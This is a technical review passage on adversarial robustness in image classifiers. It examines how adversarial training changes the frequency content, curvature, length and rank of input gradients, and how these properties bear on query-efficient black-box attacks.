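Not all standard models trained on large images have mostly low-frequency gradients. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that CLIP, a model that matches images to text, has strong gradients well into the middle and high frequencies. An attack confined to low frequencies needed an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack with 2/255.

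High-frequency content also affects whether an attack works. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, removed the high frequencies from adversarial examples, then restored them step by step. For standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy first rose to about 40% as the image became recognisable, then fell to zero as the higher-frequency part of the perturbation returned. For adversarially trained networks, accuracy rose to its usual level under attack and stayed there, which means that the low and middle frequencies were already causing the errors.

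In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) tested whether adversarial training makes a network prefer low frequencies regardless of the data. They took the DCT of every CIFAR-10 image, swapped the low and high frequencies, and transformed the result back. The flipped images contain the same information, but an object's smooth outline becomes fine texture. They then adversarially trained a DenseNet-121 on each version with an ℓ2 budget of 1, adapting the attack on the flipped images to allow the same perturbations, also flipped.

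On ordinary images, the perturbations made during training had almost all their energy at low frequencies. On flipped images, almost all of it was at high frequencies throughout training. The low-frequency bias therefore depends on the data. Architecture still has some influence, since the network trained on flipped images reached 42.3% robust accuracy, compared with 54.9% for the one trained on ordinary images. But 42.3% is far from zero, so a network can be fairly robust even when its adversarial perturbations consist of fine texture.

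Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also measured the distance to the decision boundary within separate frequency bands. For a linear classifier, the margin formula gives the distance within a subspace $S$ as

$$\|\delta_S\|_2 = \frac{m}{\|P_S w\|_2},$$

where $P_S w$ is the part of the gradient inside $S$. A long distance in a band thus means that little of the gradient lies there. Standard ImageNet and MNIST networks had short distances at low frequencies and long ones at high frequencies, while on CIFAR-10 the distances were more even. Adversarial training lengthened them in every band, and on all three datasets it did so most at high frequencies. This is odd, because the CIFAR-10 training perturbations contained hardly any high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain it by the sensitivity of training to small shifts in the data, where moving images along some directions can make the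 network stop using features in perpendicular ones.

A low-frequency gradient isn't enough for robustness either. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with all but the lowest frequencies removed. It classified 92.0% of ordinary test images correctly, and the perturbations that fooled it were mostly low-frequency. Yet its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 0.05%, compared with 51.7% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Robustness on natural images often comes with less high-frequency content in the gradient, but doesn't seem to require it.

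### Change between nearby inputs

For an attacker who estimates gradients, it matters more whether an estimate made at one point is still accurate at the next. Moving the image by a small $\delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to pairs of pixel values. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. If they are all zero everywhere, the loss is linear and the gradient is constant.

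Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured these eigenvalues for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Exact second derivatives would mislead here, because the scores of a ReLU network consist of flat pieces joined at creases, and the second derivatives on each piece are zero. They compared gradients a finite distance $h$ apart instead:

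$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)}{h}.$$

In the standard networks, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were small. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples for 10 to 20 epochs greatly reduced the curvature. In cross-sections, the decision boundary had become flatter and moved further from the image.

Curvature and distance to the boundary are connected. Let $c$ be the rise in loss needed for a misclassification, $g$ the gradient and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of $H$. If the loss is quadratic near the image, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that the shortest successful perturbation $r^\ast$ satisfies

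$$\|r^\ast\|_2 \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\|g\|_2} - 2\nu\,\frac{c^2}{\|g\|_2^3}.$$

The first term is the distance to the boundary when the loss is linear. Curvature can bring the boundary closer, so flattening the loss can make a network more robust even if the gradient at the image stays the same. They tested this by training networks with a curvature penalty instead of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained this way kept 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. Reducing curvature therefore accounts for much of the robustness, although the penalty could also have changed the gradient's length.

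Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, use a measure that does not rely on second derivatives:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big|\, L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x) \,\big|.$$

γ is the largest error, anywhere within the perturbation budget, in predicting the loss linearly from the gradient at the clean image. In their CIFAR-10 experiments at 8/255, γ was around 0.1 for networks trained against PGD with four or more steps, and around 10 for those trained with only one or two. A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3, so an error of 0.1 hardly matters, but an error of 10 makes the linear prediction useless.

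Adversarial training therefore smooths the loss only if the training attack is strong enough. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a network trained against the single-step fast gradient sign method. For about 23 epochs, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under the single-step attack. Then accuracy under PGD collapsed, and gradients at different points within the budget became almost perpendicular. *SORA* (2026) treats their measure of gradient alignment as an approximate measure of curvature, and infers that a collapsed network has high curvature in almost every direction, including random ones. In a network with a single convolutional layer, Andriushchenko and Flammarion undid most of the damage by setting one filter to zero, which raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

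The gradient of a properly trained robust network changes very little when the image changes slightly. Jiang and Chen changed every pixel value at random by up to 1/255 and took the cosine between the new gradient and the original one. The average was 0.64 for a standard ResNet-50 and 0.98 for both robust ones. It was 0.90 for a standard ViT-B transformer and 1.00 for a robust one, but only 0.36 for a standard Swin-B, another transformer. They also computed a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the closest of all these measurements to the everyday meaning of "noisy". It divides the squared length of the part of the gradient that such nearby images share by the squared length of the part that fluctuates. The ratio was about 1 for the standard ResNet-50 and 37 for one of the robust ones, so random fluctuation makes up about half of the standard network's squared gradient length and less than 3%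 of the robust network's.

### Length

Robust models also have much smaller loss gradients. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) summed the absolute values of the gradient's entries for each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The average sum was 3,013 for a standard ResNet-50 and 57 for an adversarially trained one. For Swin-B, the averages were 3,892 and 37.

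A short gradient at a particular image is weak evidence that the network is robust there, though. Ten-step PGD failed on 0.25% of images for the standard ResNet-50, and the average gradient length on those images was just 0.03, but AutoAttack fooled the network on every image. PGD's failures look like the gradient masking described earlier, which stops PGD without making the network more robust.

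Training can also penalise long gradients directly, across the whole training set. Drucker and LeCun proposed such a penalty in 1992, under the name double backpropagation, and Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tried it as a defence on small images of digits and letters. It worked well against adversarial examples made on other networks, but the penalised networks still seemed vulnerable to direct attacks. On ImageNet, later attempts never came close to adversarial training.

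Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got much closer with nearly the same penalty:

$$L_{\text{total}} = 0.8\,L(x,y) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_1 .$$

Here ε is 4/255 and σ = 0.225 rescales the pixel values. The penalty stands in for an ℓ∞ attack, much as a penalty on the ℓ2 length stands in for an ℓ2 attack. Training uses clean images only and needs five passes through the network per batch, compared with eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps. These are their results for Swin-B on ImageNet, where normalised curvature is the largest curvature divided by the gradient's length:

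| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ ε = 4/255 | Gradient length (ℓ2) | Largest curvature | Normalised curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% | 28.7 | about 10⁶ | about 10⁴ |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 0.79 | 2.15 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.1% | 0.31 | 0.75 | 2.17 |

Under AutoAttack, the network trained with the gradient penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network. The penalty only targets the gradient's length, but it also flattened the loss as much as adversarial training did, at least at the clean images. Farther from those images, along the direction of an attack, the penalised network's curvature and loss rise faster, which probably explains the 4.5-point gap in robust accuracy. The averages for the standard network are rough because a few images with extreme curvature dominate them.

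The earlier failures seem to have come largely from the choice of activation function. To minimise a penalty on the gradient, training has to differentiate the gradient, and ReLU makes that gradient discontinuous. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with the penalty, its robust accuracy was 6.8% with ReLU and 30.0% with GeLU, a smooth alternative. With adversarial training, switching from ReLU to GeLU raised robust accuracy only from 31.6% to 32.6%.

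Length, curvature and frequency are separate in principle, but training that changes one tends to change the others. A shorter gradient doesn't by itself make its direction harder to find, as long as the attacker sees precise scores, but its effect on the margin has to be considered separately.

### Why smoother gradients should need fewer queries

All this creates a puzzle. Robust models have the kind of loss that should make an attacker's job easier, if the distance to the boundary stayed the same. Take the finite difference that a score-based attacker uses to estimate the gradient along a direction $v$ of length one. Expanding the loss to second order gives

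$$\frac{L(x+hv,y)-L(x,y)}{h} \approx \nabla_x L \cdot v + \frac{h}{2}\,v^\top H v .$$

The last term is the error, and its size is at most $h/2$ times the largest curvature. Dividing this bound by the gradient's length gives $h/2$ times the normalised curvature in the table. An attacker who tolerates a given relative error could therefore use a step thousands of times longer on the adversarially trained Swin-B than on the standard one.

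Longer steps are useful when the target rounds its scores or accepts only whole pixel values, because a tiny change in the loss then disappears. The robust network's gradient is about 90 times shorter, so its loss changes less over the same distance. But it allows steps so much longer that, with the averages in the table, the measurable change in loss at equal relative error is about 50 times larger than for the standard network. That figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because the standard network's curvature varies so much between images, and the perturbation budget may not leave room for such long steps. If the attacker sees exact scores, most of the advantage disappears, because a smaller $h$ gives an accurate estimate on either network.

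The second advantage, which does not depend on rounding, is that if the gradient barely changes between steps of an attack, each new estimate can build on the old ones. Suppose an attacker on CIFAR-10 measures the gradient along 100 random perpendicular directions at each step. These capture about $\sqrt{100/3072}$ of its length, so the estimate has a cosine of 0.18 with the true gradient. If the gradient stays the same for ten steps and the attacker tries new directions each time, the combined estimate has a cosine of 0.57. If the gradient turns to an unrelated direction at every step, the old measurements don't help and the cosine stays at 0.18.

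Real standard networks lie between these extremes. Their gradients change little enough from step to step that Ilyas and colleagues saved queries this way, so the method already works fairly well on them. It should work better on robust networks, also because their gradients align more closely with the direction of largest curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the cosine between the two rose from 0.43 to 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning. If they coincided exactly, a step along the gradient would change only the gradient's length and not its direction, so the old estimate would still point the right way.

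Attacks that never estimate a gradient should benefit too. On a linear loss, the effects of Square Attack's patches add up, but on a curved one, later changes can make a previously helpful patch useless or harmful. Label-only attacks often estimate the direction of the decision boundary from points near it, which is easier when the boundary is flat.

White-box attacks show how large the advantage could be. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255:

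| Network | Accuracy under one gradient step | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially fine-tuned | 61.0% | 56.9% |

They call the fine-tuned network "easier to fool", in the sense that a simple attack does almost as well as a complex one. On CIFAR-10, estimating one full gradient by finite differences takes 3,073 queries, and estimating 20 takes 61,460. The additional 58,387 queries would fool the standard network on another 37.8% of images, but the fine-tuned network on only another 4.1%. An attacker facing the fine-tuned network could therefore stop after the first gradient and lose little.

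"Less noisy" is easy to misread, since a one-step attack still failed on 61% of images. The phrase also overstates how linear robust networks are under larger perturbation budgets. At 8/255, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network tested by Qin and colleagues kept 56.8% accuracy under a weak 20-step attack and 48.8% under their strongest one, so the last 8 points required a better search. The argument fails for networks trained against too weak an attack, because their gradients change so much within the perturbation budget that an estimate soon becomes inaccurate.

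The frequency results support the same conclusion as the curvature results. If nearly all of a robust CIFAR-10 network's gradient lay in the lowest 8-by-8 block of frequencies in each colour channel, the attacker would need to measure 192 directions instead of 3,072. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give a similar explanation for why low-frequency perturbations make black-box attacks more efficient.

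None of these works counted queries on standard and robust networks with equal margins, so it is unknown how much the easier gradient estimation reduces the query count. It is fairly clear that it does reduce it, yet attackers need more queries against robust models. Whatever makes those models harder to attack must therefore add more queries than the easier estimation removes.

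## Does adversarial training raise or lower the rank of input gradients?

The rank of each gradient, written as a matrix, doesn't determine how many dimensions the gradients of different images span together. If a classifier's gradient at a 32-by-32 greyscale image is zero everywhere except at one pixel, its matrix has rank one, the lowest rank a non-zero matrix can have. If 1,024 images each have such a gradient, with the non-zero entry at a different pixel each time, these gradients are all perpendicular and together span the whole 1,024-dimensional space. Knowing one of them doesn't help an attacker find the next. Conversely, if the gradient at every image is the same patch of random static, each gradient has rank 32, but they all lie along a single direction.

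Researchers use "rank" or "dimension" for both of these quantities and for at least three others. Adversarial training probably lowers the rank of adversarial perturbations when each is treated as a matrix of pixels. But the hypothesis of shared directions depends on the spread of gradients across many inputs, and there is less evidence about that than about any of the other quantities.

### The rank of one gradient on the pixel grid

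The singular value decomposition writes an $N$-by-$N$ colour channel as a sum of simple patterns:

$$A = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

Each pattern $u_j v_j^\top$ is a column profile multiplied by a row profile, so it has rank one. The singular value $\sigma_j$ gives the pattern's strength, and the rank of $A$ is the number of nonzero singular values. In a real gradient almost none are exactly zero, so the share of the gradient's energy in the largest few is more useful than the exact rank.

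Liu and colleagues studied this indirectly by attacking 1,000 images per model with PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack (which looks for the smallest successful perturbation), then measuring how much each singular value of the image had changed. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% were on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. The changes clustered more tightly around zero for an adversarially trained WideResNet-50 than for the standard networks. They concluded that the perturbations are low-rank, and that adversarial training makes a model resist changes along its sensitive directions.

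But a change in the image's singular values does not measure the rank of the perturbation. To first order, a perturbation $\delta$ of the image $X$ changes them by

$$\sigma_j(X+\delta) - \sigma_j(X) \approx u_j^\top \delta\, v_j ,$$

where $u_j$ and $v_j$ are the image's own profiles. A full description of $\delta$ in terms of these profiles needs every coefficient $u_i^\top \delta\, v_j$, including those where $i$ and $j$ differ. An ImageNet channel has 50,176 such coefficients, and only 224 of them affect the singular values to first order. Suppose an attacker pairs up the rows of an image and mixes each pair by a small rotation. This leaves every singular value exactly as it was, but if the image has full rank, so does the perturbation. Conversely, a rank-one perturbation will usually change all the singular values a little.

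The tighter clustering for the robust network may also have a simpler explanation. Perturbations for robust networks tend to have low frequencies, where natural images have most of their energy. These perturbations may therefore mainly change the image's largest singular values, and a change of a given size is a smaller fraction of a larger value.

Liu and colleagues also tested the perturbations themselves. When they kept only the top 20% of the singular values, the median ℓ2 length of the Carlini–Wagner perturbations rose from 2.27 to 2.44. Discarding singular values can only shorten a perturbation, so they presumably scaled the truncated version up until it fooled the model again. If the model is roughly linear near the image, a truncated perturbation that keeps a share $s$ of the energy has to be $1/\sqrt{s}$ times as long as the original. The two medians then imply that the top fifth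 of the singular values held about 87% of the energy, compared with about 54% in a large matrix of random noise. The perturbations were therefore more concentrated than noise, though far from rank one. This estimate rests on a single pair of medians, with no comparison between standard and robust models.

Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024), in *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, provide that comparison. Their attack, LoRa-PGD, builds each channel of the perturbation as the product of an $N$-by-$r$ matrix and an $r$-by-$N$ matrix, so its rank can't exceed $r$. Gradient steps update the two thin matrices, and the attack then scales their product to the ℓ2 budget, which was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on ImageNet. They ran ten steps on 5,000 images from each dataset, against one standard network and four robust ones. This table shows robust accuracy when the attack starts from a random initialisation:

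| Network | Rank at most 10% of full | Rank at most 50% of full | Ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8.0% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, most robust of four | 88.6% | 86.1% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10, least robust of four | 75.2% | 71.7% | 69.8% |
| ImageNet, standard | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, most robust of four | 69.6% | 69.0% | 67.5% |
| ImageNet, least robust of four | 35.5% | 34.2% | 30.4% |

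On CIFAR-10, 10% of full rank means rank three. Rank-three perturbations were nearly as effective as unrestricted ones of the same length on both standard and adversarially trained networks. But the table cannot show which kind of network has lower-rank gradients. PGD fools the standard networks on almost every image, often without needing the full perturbation budget, so a low-rank perturbation can still succeed on them even if it is less efficient.

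The nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, gives a better comparison. The ℓ2 length is the square root of the sum of their squares, so among perturbations of a given length, the nuclear norm is smallest when only one singular value is nonzero and largest when all $N$ are equal. Savostianova and colleagues averaged the nuclear norm over the three channels and found that it was smaller for ordinary PGD perturbations on robust models than on standard ones, on both datasets. PGD had the same ℓ2 budget on every model within a dataset, so the perturbations on robust models were concentrated in fewer singular values. This is the most direct evidence that adversarial training lowers pixel-grid rank, although it concerns perturbations after ten PGD steps and not single gradients.

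They also compared LoRa-PGD with ordinary PGD at equal nuclear norm instead of equal ℓ2 length. At 10% of full rank, LoRa-PGD reduced the accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 network to 71.8%, compared with 85.0% under ordinary PGD. But a low-rank perturbation with the same nuclear norm has a greater ℓ2 length, and at equal ℓ2 length the low-rank attack was slightly weaker, so the larger drop doesn't mean that low-rank directions are more damaging in themselves.

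The shift towards low frequencies should lower the pixel-grid rank. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar, 2020) shows that an image made only of frequencies in a $k$-by-$k$ block has a rank of at most $k$. However, a low pixel-grid rank does not prove that a gradient is smooth, because a fine checkerboard is all high frequency and also has rank one.

Jere and colleagues' main experiments vary the rank of images and don't measure the rank of gradients. They took 1,000 ImageNet validation images, kept only the largest $k$ singular values of each channel, and classified the results for every $k$. A standard ResNet-50's accuracy kept improving until about rank 100, even though the detail added between ranks 50 and 100 is hard to see. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 depended much less on that detail. It was less accurate on complete images but more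 accurate on low-rank ones, by over 20 percentage points at some ranks. CIFAR-10 networks behaved similarly.

These results show that robust networks rely less on the image's weak components, but they don't determine the rank of the gradient $G$. To first order, removing the weak components changes a score by the sum of $\sigma_j\, u_j^\top G\, v_j$ over the removed values of $j$. This sum involves only coefficients where the two profiles have the same index, which is much the same reason that Liu and colleagues' histograms don't determine the rank of the perturbation.

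Training on low-rank images does not improve robustness much either. Jere and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on images truncated to low rank and ran a targeted 20-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. On ImageNet, training on rank-30 images lowered the attack's success rate from 95.9% to 73.2% and clean accuracy from 78.4% to 69.1%. On CIFAR-10, training on rank-5 images lowered the success rate only from 99.9% to 99.3%.

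The evidence on pixel-grid rank does not help explain why robust models need more queries. If anything, it suggests they should need fewer. A rank-three perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has 549 free parameters instead of 3,072, so an attacker who searches only among low-rank perturbations has fewer parameters to estimate. This reduction does not depend on shared directions, and it should be at least as large on a robust model as on a standard one.

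### The Jacobian at one input

The Jacobian $J(x)$ of a classifier has one row per class, and each row is the input gradient of that class's score at $x$. Its rank is the number of independent directions that can change this one image's scores, to first order. Liu and colleagues use the Jacobian to prove that adversarial perturbations are low-rank. The shortest perturbation and the loss gradient are both combinations of the Jacobian's rows, so they lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than there are classes. For CIFAR-10, that is at most ten dimensions out of 3,072.

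This bound is correct, but it holds for every ten-output classifier, whether standard, robust or untrained, so it can't show how adversarial training changes the rank. The weights in the cross-entropy gradient add up to zero, so the limit is really nine. The bound also applies to only one input at a time, and the rows of the Jacobian change from image to image. If the Jacobians were unrelated, the score-difference gradients of 342 CIFAR-10 images would be enough to span all 3,072 input dimensions. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, 151 images would be enough to span all 150,528.

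The bound doesn't limit pixel-grid rank either, because any single gradient lies in the one-dimensional subspace of its own multiples, whatever its rank as a matrix. Yet Liu and colleagues use the bound to propose storing perturbations as products of two thin matrices, which works only if the pixel-grid rank is low. PGD with an ℓ∞ budget also follows the signs of the gradient, so its steps generally leave the subspace.

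The singular values of the Jacobian give more information than its rank because they measure how strongly the network amplifies small changes along a set of perpendicular input directions. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, computed them for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network at 200 test images and at adversarial versions of those images, using the outputs of the second-to-last layer instead of the class scores. Adversarial training made the singular values much smaller. In both standard and adversarially trained networks, adversarial perturbations aligned most with the directions of the largest singular values.

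Their explanation starts from the power method, a standard way to find the direction that a matrix amplifies most. It multiplies a random vector by $J$, multiplies the result by $J^\top$, rescales it and repeats. PGD is similar because each step runs the image forward through the network and then passes a gradient backward, which multiplies it by $J^\top$. Roth and colleagues proved that adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the largest amplification at each training image, under three conditions. The network must be linear within the perturbation budget, the attack's steps must be very long before projection, and the attack must maximise the distance between the clean and perturbed logits, so the theorem does not cover the usual cross-entropy loss.

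Experiments supported the prediction. Networks trained with the penalty were about as robust as adversarially trained ones, and both were much closer to linear around the data than standard networks. An older penalty, on the norms of the weight matrices, limits amplification everywhere in pixel space rather than only near the data. It left the singular values almost unchanged and added little robustness.

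A Jacobian's singular values can shrink without its rank falling. If they are 10, 1 and 1, dividing all three by ten makes the network less sensitive but keeps their proportions, so one direction still dominates. Reducing only the largest to 1 makes the three directions equally important, which raises the effective rank. A penalty on the largest amplification should push towards a higher effective rank, but the fall that Roth and colleagues measured is compatible with either outcome. In both cases the gradient becomes shorter, so the margin grows if the score gap stays the same.

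Even the complete spectrum of the Jacobian at one image would not settle the hypothesis, because each image might have a single dominant direction that differs from one image to the next.

### Gradient spread across inputs

The measure of sharing that Dohmatob and colleagues define, the sum $s_k$ of the $k$ largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of scaled gradients, also gives a guarantee for individual images. Write $\eta$ for the scaled gradient of a random image and $P_k\eta$ for its part inside the subspace of the top $k$ eigenvectors. For any $\alpha$ below $\sqrt{s_k}$,

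$$\Pr\big(\|P_k\eta\|_2 \ge \alpha\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-s_k}{1-\alpha^2}.$$

If $s_k$ is 0.9, at least 87% of images have half or more of their gradient's length inside the subspace. If $s_k$ is 0.5, this is guaranteed for only a third of images. The hypothesis depends on how often an attacker would find a good part of the gradient in a fixed set of directions, and these figures are lower bounds on that frequency.

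Dohmatob and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for two-layer networks on simulated data and for a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits as 0 or 8. With 1,000 gradients per network, the largest eigenvalue was far larger than the rest. Using its eigenvector as a single perturbation also fooled the networks on other images, and the share of images misclassified rose quickly with the perturbation budget. None of these networks was adversarially trained.

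A search found no measurements of the same spectra in a matched pair of standard and robust networks. The closest evidence is the MNIST experiment by Gupta and colleagues, in which the robust model's perturbations were spread over more directions than the standard model's. There is therefore almost no direct evidence on natural images for the hypothesis's central claim, that adversarial training disperses the gradients of different inputs.

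Other findings don't settle whether adversarial training raises or lowers the rank. Robust models' gradients shift towards low frequencies, which suggests a lower rank, but each gradient also resembles its own image, which suggests a higher one. A standard model's gradients may look like noise and still share a few directions, and nobody can judge that by eye.

The missing measurement would need only two networks with the same architecture, one standard and one adversarially trained, and one set of images to test both on. Scaling every gradient to length one, as Dohmatob and colleagues do, would keep the margin from affecting the result.

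Using a covariance matrix could distort the result, because it subtracts the average gradient and so misses a direction that all the gradients share equally. In the opening example, where every gradient is the same static, the covariance matrix is zero even though the gradients are identical. Averaging the products $\eta\eta^\top$ without subtracting the mean avoids this.

The subspace should also be tested on new images, because gradients in a small sample can appear to share structure by accident. A thousand unrelated gradients from CIFAR-10 fit perfectly into the 1,000 dimensions they span, but that subspace would hold only about a third of the energy of another unrelated gradient.

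A second approach is to remove the shared subspace and measure how much of an attack still works. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* did this by projecting perturbations onto the directions perpendicular to the subspace, which gave the two-thirds figure for seven dimensions mentioned earlier. Running the same test on a matched pair of networks, with each network's perturbation budget scaled to its margins, would show whether the robust network's perturbations depend less on its own best shared subspace.

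### Perpendicular adversarial directions at one input

Another measure counts how many mutually perpendicular perturbations fool a model at the same image. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) searched for up to 100 such perturbations around each of 500 correctly classified ImageNet images. Each perturbation had to use the full ℓ∞ budget, which was set to 4, 10 or 16 on the 256-level pixel scale. They call the result the dimension of a cone rather than a subspace, because the zero perturbation is not adversarial and a shorter version of a successful perturbation may fail.

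For a standard Inception v3, the search found more than 50 perpendicular adversarial directions at 30% of the images. For an Inception v3 adversarially trained against a single-step attack, at budgets of 10 and above, it found no adversarial direction at about 80% of the images and 90 or more at most of the others.

The 80% overstates the success of adversarial training because the search relied on the model's gradient, which is misleading near the data. The average cosine between single-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 for the standard network but only 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. When Tramèr and colleagues moved the image a small random distance before taking the single step, the error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8% for the adversarially trained network and from 69.6% to 80.0% for the standard one. The adversarially trained network therefore had many more adversarial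 directions than the search found, and the search often counted zero only because it had started in the wrong direction.

The gradient was large enough to use, with an average length of 0.17 compared with 0.10 for the standard network. But the loss curved so sharply near the image that the gradient there did not describe the loss further away. Single-step training can produce this kind of gradient masking.

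As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues propose ensemble adversarial training, which adds perturbations computed on other, fixed networks to the training data. The network being trained can't weaken those perturbations by distorting its own gradient. For an Inception v3 trained this way, only a small fraction of images had a large number of perpendicular adversarial directions. Its worst error rate under attacks transferred from other networks was 34.0%, compared with 40.8% after single-step adversarial training and 51.2% after standard training.

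However, white-box attacks that took several steps or began with the random step fooled the ensemble-trained network about as often as the one trained against single steps. The ensemble-trained network resists transferred perturbations but is not robust in the way a PGD-trained network is. Tramèr and colleagues compared a standard network with two partly defended ones, so their counts can't show what full adversarial training does.

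Even in a properly robust network, the number of perpendicular adversarial directions at an image would still not measure gradient spread, because it depends on the margin. A linear classifier has the same gradient at every image. If two perpendicular directions each make an angle of 45 degrees with that gradient, an ℓ2 perturbation along either direction crosses the boundary when the budget is at least 1.41 times the margin. A larger budget allows more perpendicular directions, so the count at each image can be high even though all images share one gradient direction. Increasing the margin lowers the count without changing the direction of any gradient.

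### The dimension of the region a model assigns to a class

The most recent of these measures starts from images rather than gradients. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the set of all pixel arrays to which a network assigns a given class with a probability above 0.9, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. The manifold for "cat" includes photographs of cats, but also any static that the network confidently labels "cat".

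To sample this region, they start from an image of uniform random noise and raise the probability of the class by gradient ascent, clipping the pixel values to the allowed range, until it exceeds 0.9. From up to a million such samples, they compute a covariance matrix with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ and take its participation ratio:

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

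The participation ratio is 1 if the samples vary along one direction, and equals the number of pixel values if they vary equally along all directions. A second estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, and gives a lower bound for regions of high dimension.

For a standard WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose. It reached about 250 for the most robust networks, still some 25 times the figure for photographs. The nearest-neighbour estimate showed the same trend. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs, and the networks' ratio again fell as robustness rose.

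The participation ratio varies widely between classes, which the averages do not show. In a network with 43.2% robust accuracy, it ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and samples from every class still looked like noise. In a network with 71.1% robust accuracy, it was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and some samples from these classes were recognisable as animals.

Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples exist because of high dimension. A region that extends along nearly all directions of pixel space passes close to almost every image, so a small perturbation can enter it. In a toy model, they treat the region as an ellipsoid of dimension $d$ placed at random in a $D$-dimensional cube. The perpendicular part of a random point's squared distance to the ellipsoid averages $(D-d)/6$. With $D$ = 3,072, that is 2 when $d$ = 3,060 and 470 when $d$ = 250.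 In the real networks, the squared distance from random noise to the region also rose as the participation ratio fell, from almost zero to about 600. The distance from natural images closely tracked the distance from noise.

The correlation is clear, but the participation ratio describes how the samples vary and probably does not measure the dimension of the region itself. A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so if an image lies in the region, all sufficiently similar images do too. Strictly, the region therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not. The samples start as uniform noise, which has a variance of 1/12, or 0.083, in every direction. If a standard network classifies the noise as a cat after only a tiny change, the samples remain almost pure noise, and their participation ratio will be close to 3,072 whatever the shape of the region.

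The spectra fit this reading. The standard networks' eigenvalues formed a narrow peak around 0.1, close to the variance of the starting noise, and their samples had the flat frequency spectrum of static. A robust network requires a longer path, which changes the samples more. If the path added a variance of 6 along each of ten directions and left the noise unchanged along the rest, the participation ratio would drop to about 255, near the value for the most robust networks, even though the samples would still vary along all 3,072 directions. Part of the correlation between low dimension and robustness may therefore be an uncontroversial correlation between distance and robustness.

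Even in the most robust networks, the few strong directions of the samples align only slightly better than chance with those of real photographs, although the networks' gradients resemble the image. Salvatore and colleagues compared the leading eigenvectors needed to explain 90% of the variance of natural images with the same number from each network's samples. For standard networks, alignment was at chance level. Including more of a network's eigenvectors improved the match at almost the rate expected from random directions.

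This result is consistent with the finding that robust gradients look like the image. Those gradients come from individual photographs, where they can follow existing edges, while the samples start from noise, which has no edges. The leading eigenvectors of photographs also describe what varies most across a whole class, such as overall brightness, which is of little use for classification. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the main directions of variation in ordinary photographs would give an attacker a ready-made subspace for a robust model.

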